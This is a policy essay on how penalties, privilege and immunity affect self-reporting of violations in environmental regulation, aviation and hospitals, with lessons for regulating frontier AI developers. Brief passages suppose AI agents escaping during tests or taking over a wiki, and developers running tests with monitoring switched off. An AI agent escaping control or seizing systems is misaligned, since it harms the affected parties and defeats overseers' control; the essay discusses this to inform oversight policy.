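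EPA still offered the Audit Policy on essentially the same terms in 2026, but its approach to enforcement has become milder. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) reports that on December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, told staff to put quick compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement and long negotiations in civil cases. ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* argues that the Audit Policy is as important as before under this "Compliance First" approach. But companies may report less if the approach leads to fewer inspections or smaller penalties.

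### What the states added

Oregon passed the first strong audit privilege law in 1993, and most of the others followed within five years. Hester counts 27 states that have enacted privilege or immunity statutes. Four of them, Idaho, Illinois, Montana and New Hampshire, later repealed their laws or let them expire. Another 19 states have non-statutory policies that reduce penalties, and many of these policies are similar to the EPA's.

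Audit privilege keeps a company's audit report out of legal proceedings. It usually doesn't cover information that the company must report, and a company typically loses it by failing to correct violations that the audit finds. Immunity spares the company a penalty for a violation that it finds and discloses. Privilege mainly encourages companies to look for problems, since they can benefit from it without telling the government anything, whereas immunity gives them a reason to report what they find.

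Guerrero and Innes found that 22 states had enacted environmental audit immunity laws and that 20 of these states also granted privilege. Four more states granted privilege alone. Of these 26 states, 18 limited the protection to civil and administrative cases, and eight extended it to criminal cases.

The EPA opposed both kinds of law. An audit report may explain what caused a violation, how much damage it did and how to prevent another. The EPA objected that privilege lets companies hide this information from investigators and from people harmed by the pollution. It objected to immunity because federal law requires states to be able to impose penalties that match the seriousness of a violation. The agency argued that its own policy gave companies enough reason to audit "without secrecy".

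The EPA had some power to enforce this view, because most states run federal environmental programs with its permission. It threatened to withhold that permission from states whose audit laws went too far. Texas and Michigan amended theirs in 1997 to satisfy federal requirements on enforcement and public access.

Hester, who has worked on audits and privilege disputes, replies that almost two decades of state privilege laws did not weaken enforcement or reduce public access to information. But Hester concedes that similar reasoning can also be used against the privilege laws, because auditing also flourished under the EPA's policy, which offers no privilege.

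State laws also give managers limited protection from federal prosecutors. According to the EPA, federal courts had unanimously refused by 2000 to recognize an environmental audit privilege in government investigations. Even in a state with the most generous law, a manager could therefore face federal charges based partly on the company's own audit.

### Did the state laws change what companies did?

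The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, surveyed environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities in 1998. It compared states with privilege or immunity laws, states with audit policies and states with neither. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, have no effect, report these results:

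| Share of facilities that | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducted audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Conducted audits at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

No difference in auditing between the groups of states was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audit program, and 27% said it had made only a minor difference.

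This is evidence against the more ambitious claims for these laws, but it has weaknesses. The EPA, a committed opponent of the laws, paid for the study, though it did not design the questions or conduct the interviews. Stoner and Miller both worked for the agency. Only 41% of the facilities responded. The survey covered facilities with major environmental permits, most of which were already auditing before the laws passed, so it could easily have missed an effect on smaller companies. Interviewers asked whether a facility had ever reported a violation, so the answers included reports made before the laws existed. The study also grouped privilege and immunity together, which could hide an effect of one of them.

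Its findings on motives may be more useful. About 90% of the facilities that audited said a very important reason was to find and fix violations before an inspector found them. Among the roughly 200 that didn't audit, the most common explanation was that they had few compliance problems, followed by fear that regulators would obtain the audit report and use it against them. In states with audit laws, 47% of the non-auditing facilities called this fear very important, compared with 36% in states with audit policies. The laws evidently hadn't reassured everyone, although the states that passed them may be ones where companies were already more worried.

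Stafford later studied the effects of privilege and immunity laws separately. She matched a list of the facilities that disclosed violations to the EPA in 2001 with records of about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, and found that 325 of the hazardous-waste facilities had disclosed. She used a statistical model to estimate how a facility's size, its inspection history and its state's laws affected the chance that it would disclose.

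Immunity from civil penalties was associated with more reporting. It roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of making a disclosure in a given year, from about 0.02% to about 0.04%. Privilege had no significant effect. Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes auditing safer but gives a company no direct reason to report what it finds.

A typical facility was also more likely to report violations if inspectors had visited it in the previous five years, and this difference was about as large as the one for immunity. When Stafford restricted the analysis to about 35,000 facilities that produced large amounts of waste, only the difference for past inspections remained significant, so that finding is more robust. But some of the difference may arise because inspectors visit facilities that have more violations to report, since her model could not measure violations that nobody found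 or disclosed.

The immunity result is also somewhat puzzling, because the disclosures went to the EPA, and a state's immunity law does not bind a federal agency. But the EPA generally defers to state penalty reductions that meet its minimum requirements, which may explain part of the result. States with immunity laws could also differ in other ways that make companies more willing to report.

Short and Toffel (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Coerced Confessions*, with a large dataset on facilities that had used the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Most of the state immunity laws cover only civil and administrative penalties, despite the word "prosecution", so the result shows little about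 how companies would respond to an offer to keep executives out of prison.

The EPA's regional offices combined the threat of enforcement with lower penalties for companies that disclosed violations. In 1996, the Midwest office wrote to 22 small steel mills, told them that inspections would begin the next year, and offered reduced penalties to any that audited themselves first. Twelve disclosed violations and paid no penalties for them. In Missouri, the agency gave rock-crushing companies three months to admit that they had skipped emissions tests, and 45 came forward about 70 plants. They paid an average of about $20,000 each, while the last holdout settled for about $400,000, according to Stoner and Miller.

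Neither program had a control group, but the response rate was far higher than the one facility in a thousand that normally used the Audit Policy. Both programs gave companies a date after which not reporting would be riskier. An AI regulator could do the same by announcing that it will examine the logs of cybersecurity tests at every frontier developer, and offering reduced penalties for incidents reported before the examinations begin. It would need the authority and staff to inspect the logs, or developers would have little reason to believe the announcement.

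### Mostly paperwork

The number of reports matters less if companies report only trivial violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the cases in the EPA's Audit Policy files from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators found. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping, according to Stafford's summary. The disclosed violations were also less serious than those the EPA found, as measured by fines before any discount for disclosure.

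A missing report can be dangerous. If a factory doesn't tell the fire department that it stores toxic chemicals, firefighters could die. But the average fines suggest that most of the disclosed cases were less dangerous than that.

Several explanations are plausible. Audits may be better at finding missing forms than leaking pipes. The policy excludes the most harmful violations, and it still makes companies give up the money they saved by not complying. That amount is often small for a paperwork violation and large for missing pollution equipment. Companies may also hide their serious violations, and the violations they report don't show how often this happens.

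Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested that some companies report minor violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away. Stafford found that this could work. A typical facility had a 1.87% chance of an inspection in 2002 if it had disclosed nothing the year before, and a 0.04% chance if it had disclosed a violation. For facilities with a record of violations, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. These estimates rest on few disclosures, and they don't show that any company reported for this reason. Still, if an AI regulator relaxed its scrutiny of every developer that reported an incident, developers could avoid scrutiny by reporting minor ones.

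### Violations, pollution and inspections

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found, like Stafford, that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations. They also found that companies that reported and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seems to have been deserved on average. But the companies chose to take part, so managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more likely to report, and the reporting itself may have contributed little.

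An earlier study, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005), followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. Stafford estimated the chance that inspectors would find a violation at a typical facility, allowing for the fact that they don't visit every facility each year. In her example, the chance was 21% without any audit policy and 18% with the federal policy, though the federal policy's effect was not statistically significant in most regions of the country.

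Guerrero and Innes studied pollution itself, using data on toxic emissions and clean-air inspections for 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They compared industries before and after their states adopted the laws. The table shows their results alongside Stafford's. Here, "penalty reductions" means state laws and policies that reduce penalties much as the EPA does.

| State protection | Chance of reporting | Chance that inspectors find a violation | Toxic emissions | Number of inspections |
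|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | No significant change | Down 3 points | Down about 16% | Down 5–15% |
| Immunity | Up about 0.02 points | Up 1 point | Up about 12% | Up 7–17% |
| Penalty reductions | Up about 0.01 points | Down 4 points | Down, though not always significantly | Down 5–10% |

The first two columns of results come from Stafford's two studies and the last two from Guerrero and Innes. The emissions figures come from one version of their model, and another version gives smaller changes in the same directions. Stafford's one-point increase for immunity could be due to chance, and it applies to states that already had privilege. In her estimates, states with both protections still had fewer violations than states with neither.

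Overall, the results favor privilege and partial penalty reductions over complete immunity. Complete immunity seems to bring in more reports, but pollution may also rise, presumably because companies take less care when they can avoid any penalty by confessing. Subjects in Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory experiment also reported more and took less care when the fine for disclosed violations fell. Complete immunity would look like the most successful policy if only disclosures were counted.

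Privilege laws show the opposite pattern, with no increase in reporting but less pollution. Companies may have audited more and fixed what they found without telling anyone. That would be a good result for a leaking tank, which the company can usually repair itself, but a worse one for an AI flaw that other developers may share.

### Civil penalties and prison

Most of this evidence concerns financial penalties. Stafford measured immunity from civil penalties, and the survey of state laws did not separate civil from criminal protection. The EPA's policy offers criminal protection only to companies, and even then the agency promises only that it will not recommend prosecution.

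Guerrero and Innes come closest to isolating the effect of criminal liability, because they compared states that limited immunity to civil and administrative cases with states that also extended it to criminal ones. Immunity was associated with higher emissions and more inspections in both groups, but both increases were smaller where it covered criminal cases. They suggest that even a remote risk of prosecution can discourage managers from setting up an audit program, so removing that risk leads to more auditing without much loss of care.

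Extending privilege to criminal cases seemed to have the reverse effect. Emissions were slightly higher than under a privilege limited to civil cases, and inspections were more frequent. Guerrero and Innes think managers took less care when prosecutors could not use the audit as evidence. If both explanations are right, a law that protects managers from prosecution for violations they report would work better than one that hides the company's records from prosecutors.

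The data can't confirm either explanation, because they cover emissions and inspections but not auditing, reporting or managers' fears. Only eight states extended protection to criminal cases, and those states may have differed from the rest in many other ways. Even with state protection, managers could still face federal prosecution, so no manager in the data was fully safe from prison.

Civil immunity was associated with more reporting, which suggests that even the prospect of a fine deters some companies from reporting violations. The threat of prison might deter more of them, but it would also give managers a stronger reason to prevent violations. Comparing these two effects would require a state to make managers newly liable to prosecution and count the reports before and after, and no state did this.

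## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

Aviation comes closer to that comparison. In 2000, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near miss. The next year, the Danish parliament shielded controllers and pilots from prosecution for most of the errors they reported. Both countries have counts of reports from before and after these events. The best-known reporting scheme, which is American, predates both events and gives no protection from prosecution.

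### How the American system works

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines.

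The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to create a confidential incident reporting program, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. The agency recognized that this role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system began operating on April 15, 1976, NASA says. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator. They add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to want reports, because reports may make the regulators' own work look bad.

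Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report incidents to NASA on a form, which has a strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and send it back, and remove names and other identifying details from the report before it goes into a public database.

The reporter keeps the strip as proof. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for instance from radar records, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and doesn't show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence against the pilot, though it can use other evidence, a kind of protection known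 as use immunity.

Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot 100 days' pay and the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the violation. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 10 days' pay. Reporting adds almost no risk, because NASA doesn't tell the FAA who reported, and if the FAA finds out anyway, the pilot can avoid the suspension by showing the strip NASA returns as proof of the report. The pilot therefore does better by reporting even if the chance of discovery is tiny, whereas under the EPA's Audit Policy a company that is unlikely to be caught can do better by staying silent.

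The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the FAA and the national accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached. Investigators examine accidents whether or not the pilot reports them to NASA, so extending the waiver to accidents would produce little new information. If it covered crimes, a drug smuggler could get a promise of confidentiality by reporting the crime.

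In *Drawing the Line*, a report for the Dutch parliament, the Leiden University psychologist Hudson questions the exclusion of accidents. Luck often decides whether a mistake ends in an accident or a near miss, so two people who make the same mistake can get very different treatment.

NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first part of 2025, a pace of about 130,000 a year, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines. This shows that people in aviation will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but it is weak evidence of how fear of prison affects reporting, because American pilots had little reason to fear prison when the system was growing. Hudson cites a congressional note from 2000 that counted 306 accidents involving US airlines since 1982, with more than 2,000 deaths. None had led to a criminal prosecution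 until after the ValuJet crash of 1996.

### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish air traffic controllers were already required to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. They reported about 15 a year. Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic and considerably more incident reports. In 2000 the head of the Danish controllers' association explained on national television that controllers did not report incidents because they feared punishment and exposure. Parliament took up the complaint and unanimously passed a new law in May 2001.

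Under Danish law, people who report an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offense. Employers can still retrain controllers or take them off duty if their skills have declined, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

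A pilot's report can't incriminate a controller who reports the same event, and vice versa, so each has a reason to report in case the other does. Members of a cartel face similar pressure, but in aviation the second person to report gets the same protection as the first.

Reports from Danish air traffic controllers are often said to have risen from 15 to 980 in a year. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an industry guide, lists a rise from about 15 to more than 900 among the benefits of not punishing honest mistakes. It attributes the numbers to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that employs the controllers.

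EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, published Naviair's own account in *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006). Naviair warns there that the two numbers "cannot be compared directly", because the new law required controllers to report many kinds of events they had not had to report before. It considers losses of separation the fair comparison. Reports of these roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years after the change, while the famous figure suggests a 65-fold increase.

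The smaller number is better evidence. Controllers had to report losses of separation both before and after 2001, so a new duty can't explain the rise. The rise is also too large to be chance, and it seems unlikely that controllers began letting three times as many aircraft get too close. But Denmark changed several things at once. The law removed the threat of prosecution, but it also made reports confidential and made failing to report punishable by a fine. Naviair also wrote to every controller and ran a large briefing campaign. The Danish press had been covering safety lapses aggressively, so some controllers may have feared press coverage more than prosecution.

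Pilots also reported more. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, puts the increase at over 75%. However, reporting had been voluntary under the old system, so the new duty to report may account for much of the increase.

### The Schiphol prosecution

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared the takeoff, believing that the 747 had already crossed. The trainee's coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, an assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, and the buttons on a new lighting panel were ambiguous. After its investigation, LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control agency,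 made 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than individuals.

Prosecutors charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner, an offense that doesn't require harm. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that in August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each, and that in September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

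SKYbrary adds that reports from controllers fell by 50% during the case, but gives no source. An earlier FlightGlobal article says they "halved" and attributes the figure to the Dutch agency. The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, a trade association for air traffic control providers, includes LVNL's own numbers, which cover reported incidents caused by air traffic control.

| Year | Reports | Stage of the case |
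|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutors bring charges |
| 2001 | 36 | Two controllers convicted |
| 2002 | 26 | All three found guilty on appeal |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

The largest fall is 42%, from 45 reports in 2000 to 26 in 2002, so "about half" is a slight exaggeration. The bigger problem is that the series begins in 2000, so it includes at most one year of reports from before the charges and none from before the incident. Reports may have been unusually high in 2000. With counts this small, chance alone could also produce a drop of this size, though only occasionally. Controllers may also have made fewer mistakes because LVNL was fixing the problems its investigation had found.

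The recovery doesn't fit the usual account well, because reports were back at 45 in 2004, two years before the date CANSO's guide gives for legal protection of Dutch reporters. Perhaps the fear faded once the case was over, or perhaps the number of reports would have fallen and risen anyway.

Some evidence points to the prosecution as the cause of the drop in reports. A EUROCONTROL safety official told FlightGlobal that other European countries had not reported a similar drop, which makes a Europe-wide cause less likely. LVNL also says that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents after the verdict and cooperated less with investigations. LVNL was campaigning for legal protection, so it had an interest in saying this. If the claim is true, the loss of detail could be as damaging as the drop in the number of reports.

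Neither country had a proper control group, and neither count measures how many incidents happened. The two episodes point in the same direction, and the Danish evidence is stronger because the change was larger and lasted. If the Dutch fall in reporting was real, a very small punishment caused it. The appeal court acknowledged that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives. For people who have never been in trouble with the law, being charged may be most of the punishment, so a light maximum sentence might do little to reassure them.

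### Who draws the line

Aviation tries to reconcile learning and punishment through "just culture", a term associated with the British psychologist James Reason. Under this approach, organizations punish gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts, but not honest mistakes that fit a person's training and experience. Reason rejected a complete amnesty because it would also protect those who knowingly endanger others. In the foreword to GAIN's guide, he estimated that organizations find only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events culpable.

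Investigators commonly use the substitution test to decide whether an individual is to blame. They ask whether someone else with the same training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. Gross negligence is harder to define. EUROCONTROL's guide describes it as failing to use even the slightest care, in a way that shows recklessness or willful disregard for safety, while GAIN equates it with consciously taking an unjustified risk.

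Someone has to judge whether an error was gross negligence after the outcome is known. Hudson cites experiments on hindsight bias, which found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. A prosecutor may sincerely see recklessness in a decision that seemed routine to the controller. Controllers deciding whether to report have to guess what that prosecutor will think, so a promise that excludes gross negligence reassures them less than it seems to. Hudson says workers tend to see the official flowchart for sorting errors from offenses as "ten ways to get sacked".

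Hudson proposes that prosecutors and the industry agree in advance on a public list of unacceptable acts, such as working drunk, horseplay, or using the wrong tools when the right ones are available. People can recognize these acts as wrong while doing them, whatever the outcome. Everything else would be immune, and reporting it would be compulsory.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Dutch ministers refused to repeal the offense used in the Schiphol case because they wanted to keep it as a safety net. They relied instead on an instruction that tells prosecutors to bring charges only for intent or gross negligence. According to CANSO's guide, prosecutors also meet the industry four times a year to discuss real cases, so both sides gradually learn which conduct warrants charges.

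This hasn't removed the fear. In *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture*, Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh recall an audience member at a 2023 safety meeting objecting, "Being a suspect is not compatible with Just Culture!" Elsewhere in Europe, courts still convict controllers over near misses. In *Just Culture*, Brüggen discusses a Swiss controller whose conviction became final. Two aircraft had come too close, but automatic warnings had prevented a collision.

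### From the cockpit to the boardroom

Aviation's confidential reporting schemes protect pilots and air traffic controllers. Hospitals have copied them for doctors and nurses, and some proposals for AI reporting borrow from them, but a chief executive's position differs from a pilot's.

A just culture protects honest mistakes, such as a pilot misreading an altimeter, much more readily than deliberate risks. An executive who releases a model without a promised evaluation, or runs a risky test with monitoring switched off, has usually decided to do so after days or weeks of discussion. Some of these decisions are reasonable and turn out badly, but many executives would still have uncertain protection or none. Hudson's preferred version of just culture even increases the consequences for managers who make it hard for their staff to report.

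Removing names also works less well in AI than in aviation. A report about an unnamed pilot at an unnamed airline could describe thousands of people. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one had lost control of a particular agent and look up its chief executive.

The lesson applies better to engineers and safety researchers. They are often the first to see that an agent has escaped, and may have caused the escape by misconfiguring a test. An airline's chief executive can't stop a pilot from reporting an incident to NASA. If AI staff had a similar channel, the public would depend less on what their executives were willing to disclose.

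Rules that protect only the person who reports an incident could leave executives more exposed. Under the Dutch instruction, prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it against anyone else. Under a similar rule, an engineer at an AI developer could report an incident safely and still supply the evidence that convicts the chief executive. Executives may prefer to keep incidents from their engineers unless the law also protects executives who report.

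## Medical error reporting in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed confidential reporting from aviation, but most hospital reports go to an employer who can discipline the person who filed them. Prosecutors in the United States and Britain rarely charge doctors or nurses over honest mistakes, while Japanese prosecutors did so regularly for about a decade. Hospital data can therefore show how much people report when prison is unlikely and, less clearly, how reporting changes when prison is more likely.

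### Underreporting without prosecutions

American prosecutors brought about 25 cases over medical errors between 1982 and 2001, according to *Doctor as criminal* (Starkey and Maeda, 2010). Most involved extreme negligence, such as a surgeon operating while drunk. With prosecution so rare, American hospitals should know about most of the harm they cause if fear of prison is the main reason staff don't report errors.

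Hospital staff don't report most of the harm that patients suffer. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checks this by looking for harm in the records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, and then asking each hospital whether its own system recorded the event. HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that incident reports had captured only 14% of these events. Administrators said that staff had not seen another 61% as reportable, and that the other 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

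Fear could explain why many events in the last group went unreported. It might also explain some in the larger group, since calling an event a "known complication" is convenient for the person who caused it. But the simplest explanation is that most staff who didn't report an event didn't think it needed reporting.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed half of the harm events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that for another 16% it was unclear whether hospitals had recorded them, which leaves only about a third that they had definitely captured. This may not be an improvement on the earlier 14%, because the later study also counted events that hospitals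 had picked up through other kinds of surveillance.

The reasons for not reporting events had changed little. Staff attributed 46% of the missed events to known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. They found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and 16% did not meet the hospital's own reporting criteria. Some hospitals asked for reports only of serious injuries and deaths. OpenAI's silence about its agents' takeover of a German wiki may also have resulted from how the company classified the incident.

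Hospitals disclosed even less to outsiders. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had recorded 94 of the harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to the authorities, but they reported five. They volunteered seven of the other 79. The numbers are small, but the hospitals already knew about these events, so ignorance can't explain the missing reports, and fear of prison probably doesn't either.

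Low reporting is weak evidence that the threat of prosecution suppresses reports. An AI regulator that removed the threat altogether should still expect to miss many incidents unless it also clearly defined what counts as one.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was due to receive Versed, a sedative. Her nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but it listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught then used an override that unlocked many more drugs, searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey died the next day.

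Vaught reported the mistake promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney, 2024). But the hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and it negotiated a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. The death certificate gave the cause as "natural". A federal inspection report, as described by the television station WBIR, indicates that a Vanderbilt doctor told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of bleeding and that talk of a medication error was "hearsay".

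The authorities learned of the error from an anonymous tip on October 3, 2018, according to a timeline from UT Law CLE, which runs courses for lawyers. Three weeks later the state decided not to discipline Vaught. Federal inspectors then made a surprise visit to the hospital and published their findings. In February 2019 a grand jury indicted Vaught, and the state later reversed its decision and revoked her nursing license. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, according to CHEST's *Joint Statement on the Conviction of RaDonda Vaught* (2022).

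Vanderbilt faced only light consequences. Federal officials threatened to suspend its Medicare payments but relented after the hospital submitted a plan of correction (Becker's Hospital Review, *Former Vanderbilt nurse indicted on reckless homicide charge after fatal medication error*). An agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the state health department thought the hospital carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". The agent had also found the death certificate odd but did not investigate it as a possible crime. The hospital's chief executive has admitted that its response was "too limited" (Fortune, 2022).

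Nurses concluded that honesty had ruined Vaught, which is only partly right. Her report did not lead directly to the charges, because the hospital withheld it for ten months and the authorities heard about the error from someone else. She might have been charged even if she had said nothing. But she also gained nothing by reporting the error, and no rule required her employer, the nursing board or the prosecutors to give her credit for it.

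The hospital's behavior is more relevant to a law aimed at executives. It hid the error more than a year before prosecutors charged anyone, when no administrator had much reason to fear prison. Embarrassment, a possible lawsuit and the prospect of an inspection seem to have been enough reason to hide it. The hospital's managers faced a low chance of detection (p), and the extra penalty for concealment (K) turned out to be roughly zero.

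Prosecutors also charged the person closest to the harm, although the cabinets had technical problems and a former colleague testified that nurses could use overrides to get around the delays. An AI law that made negligence a crime for everyone involved could easily have the same result, because it is easier to prove that an engineer misconfigured a test than that a chief executive allowed the company to run tests carelessly.

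### What nurses said and what they reported

Professional bodies predicted that the verdict would stop nurses from admitting mistakes. The American Hospital Association warned of a "chilling effect", according to LDM Law's *The criminal prosecution of medical errors* (2022).

Nurses did say they were afraid. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers at one academic hospital in the months after the verdict. All agreed that the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors, and one expected reluctance to report even minor ones. Several said they would take fewer verbal orders or be more careful with overrides. The sample was small and the study didn't count the nurses' error reports, so it can't measure how fear affected reporting.

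Much of what the nurses described was unrelated to criminal law. Some had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Others were most upset that Vaught's employer had abandoned her. In an earlier survey in Washington State, conducted after a nurse made a fatal dosing error but was not prosecuted, half of the nurses thought a mistake would be held against them, and close to a third hesitated to report because of punitive reactions from management.

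National survey data also show that distrust was widespread before the Vaught verdict. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) reports that more than 45% of health workers felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59% worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel file. In the 2024 national survey, 64% said that leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The questions differ, so the figures can't show whether the verdict increased distrust.

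Pennsylvania has data on actual reporting because its hospitals must send the state a confidential report of every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. The number of reports fell 11%, from 288,882 in 2021 (Kepner and Jones, 2022, *Patient safety trends in 2021*) to 256,679 in 2022, the year of the verdict. This drop is consistent with a chilling effect but is not enough to establish one.

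The rest of the series doesn't support that explanation. Reports per day of hospital care fell only 5.4%, according to a later update by Kepner. This was the third yearly fall in a row, so the decline began in 2020, two years before the verdict. That was the year after Vaught's indictment, but also the year the pandemic filled hospitals and exhausted their staff. Outpatient surgery centers, whose nurses had presumably heard about the case too, reported at their highest rate since at least 2012.

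*Patient safety trends in 2022* (2023) found that reports of incidents, which in Pennsylvania mean events that did not injure the patient, fell in 2022 while reports of serious events rose. Staff might report fewer incidents because they are frightened and a near miss is easier to hide than an injury, or because they are too overworked to write up events that harmed nobody.

Any effect seems to have faded, and the large, lasting collapse in reporting that many people predicted did not happen in Pennsylvania. The hospital rate there rose about 15%, from 27.9 reports per 1,000 patient days in 2022 to 32.0 in 2025 (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). A rising rate can reflect more errors as well as more candor, and Kepner and Jones caution that changes from year to year may simply reflect how facilities report. The data also can't rule out a fall in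 reporting by nurses in Tennessee, or in reports of the mistakes most likely to interest a prosecutor.

Nurses may have concluded that prosecution was still very unlikely. *One year after landmark case, criminal convictions remain a risk for providers* reports that one defense lawyer thought such cases had become more visible since Vaught but probably not more common. Executives at frontier AI developers could be less confident of avoiding prosecution. The United States has millions of nurses but only a handful of these executives, and a prosecutor who wanted to use a new AI law would know who they all were.

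### Japan: more prosecutions and more reports

A patient at Hiroo General Hospital in Tokyo died in 1999 after a nurse injected an antiseptic, believing it was a blood thinner. Another nurse had left the antiseptic on a cart. Prosecutors charged the two nurses, a doctor and the hospital's director, and all were convicted, with fines and suspended prison terms.

The director's crime in the Hiroo case was concealment. Article 21 of Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act requires doctors to report an "unusual death" to the police within 24 hours. Lawmakers intended the rule for cases of foul play, but in 1994 the country's society of legal medicine interpreted it to include deaths that treatment might have caused. Few doctors paid attention until the Hiroo case.

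Reports to the police then rose from 20 in 1999 to 199 in 2004. Starkey and Maeda found that doctors accounted for the growth, while reports from relatives and others stayed roughly flat. Police also sent more medical cases to prosecutors, up from three in 1997 to 91 in 2005, according to police figures published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2007).

So doctors reported far more deaths while prosecutors were charging far more doctors. This is the reverse of a chilling effect, and the reporting inequality suggests why. The Hiroo convictions made K, which had gone unenforced, a real threat, and the press and bereaved families had become much more likely to expose a hidden error. A report was also fairly unlikely to end in a conviction. Between 1998 and 2008 the police received about 170 reports a year and sent about 61 cases to prosecutors. Only 23% of such cases went to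 trial, and nearly all of those trials ended in conviction. That is roughly one conviction for every 13 reports, though reports and prosecutions from the same year don't always concern the same cases.

Starkey and Maeda warn that the reasons for the increase are unclear. Some doctors may simply have learned that the duty existed, and some families may have threatened to call the police themselves. The figures also cover only deaths, which are hard to hide completely. They exclude near misses, which Article 21 doesn't cover and an AI developer could conceal much more easily.

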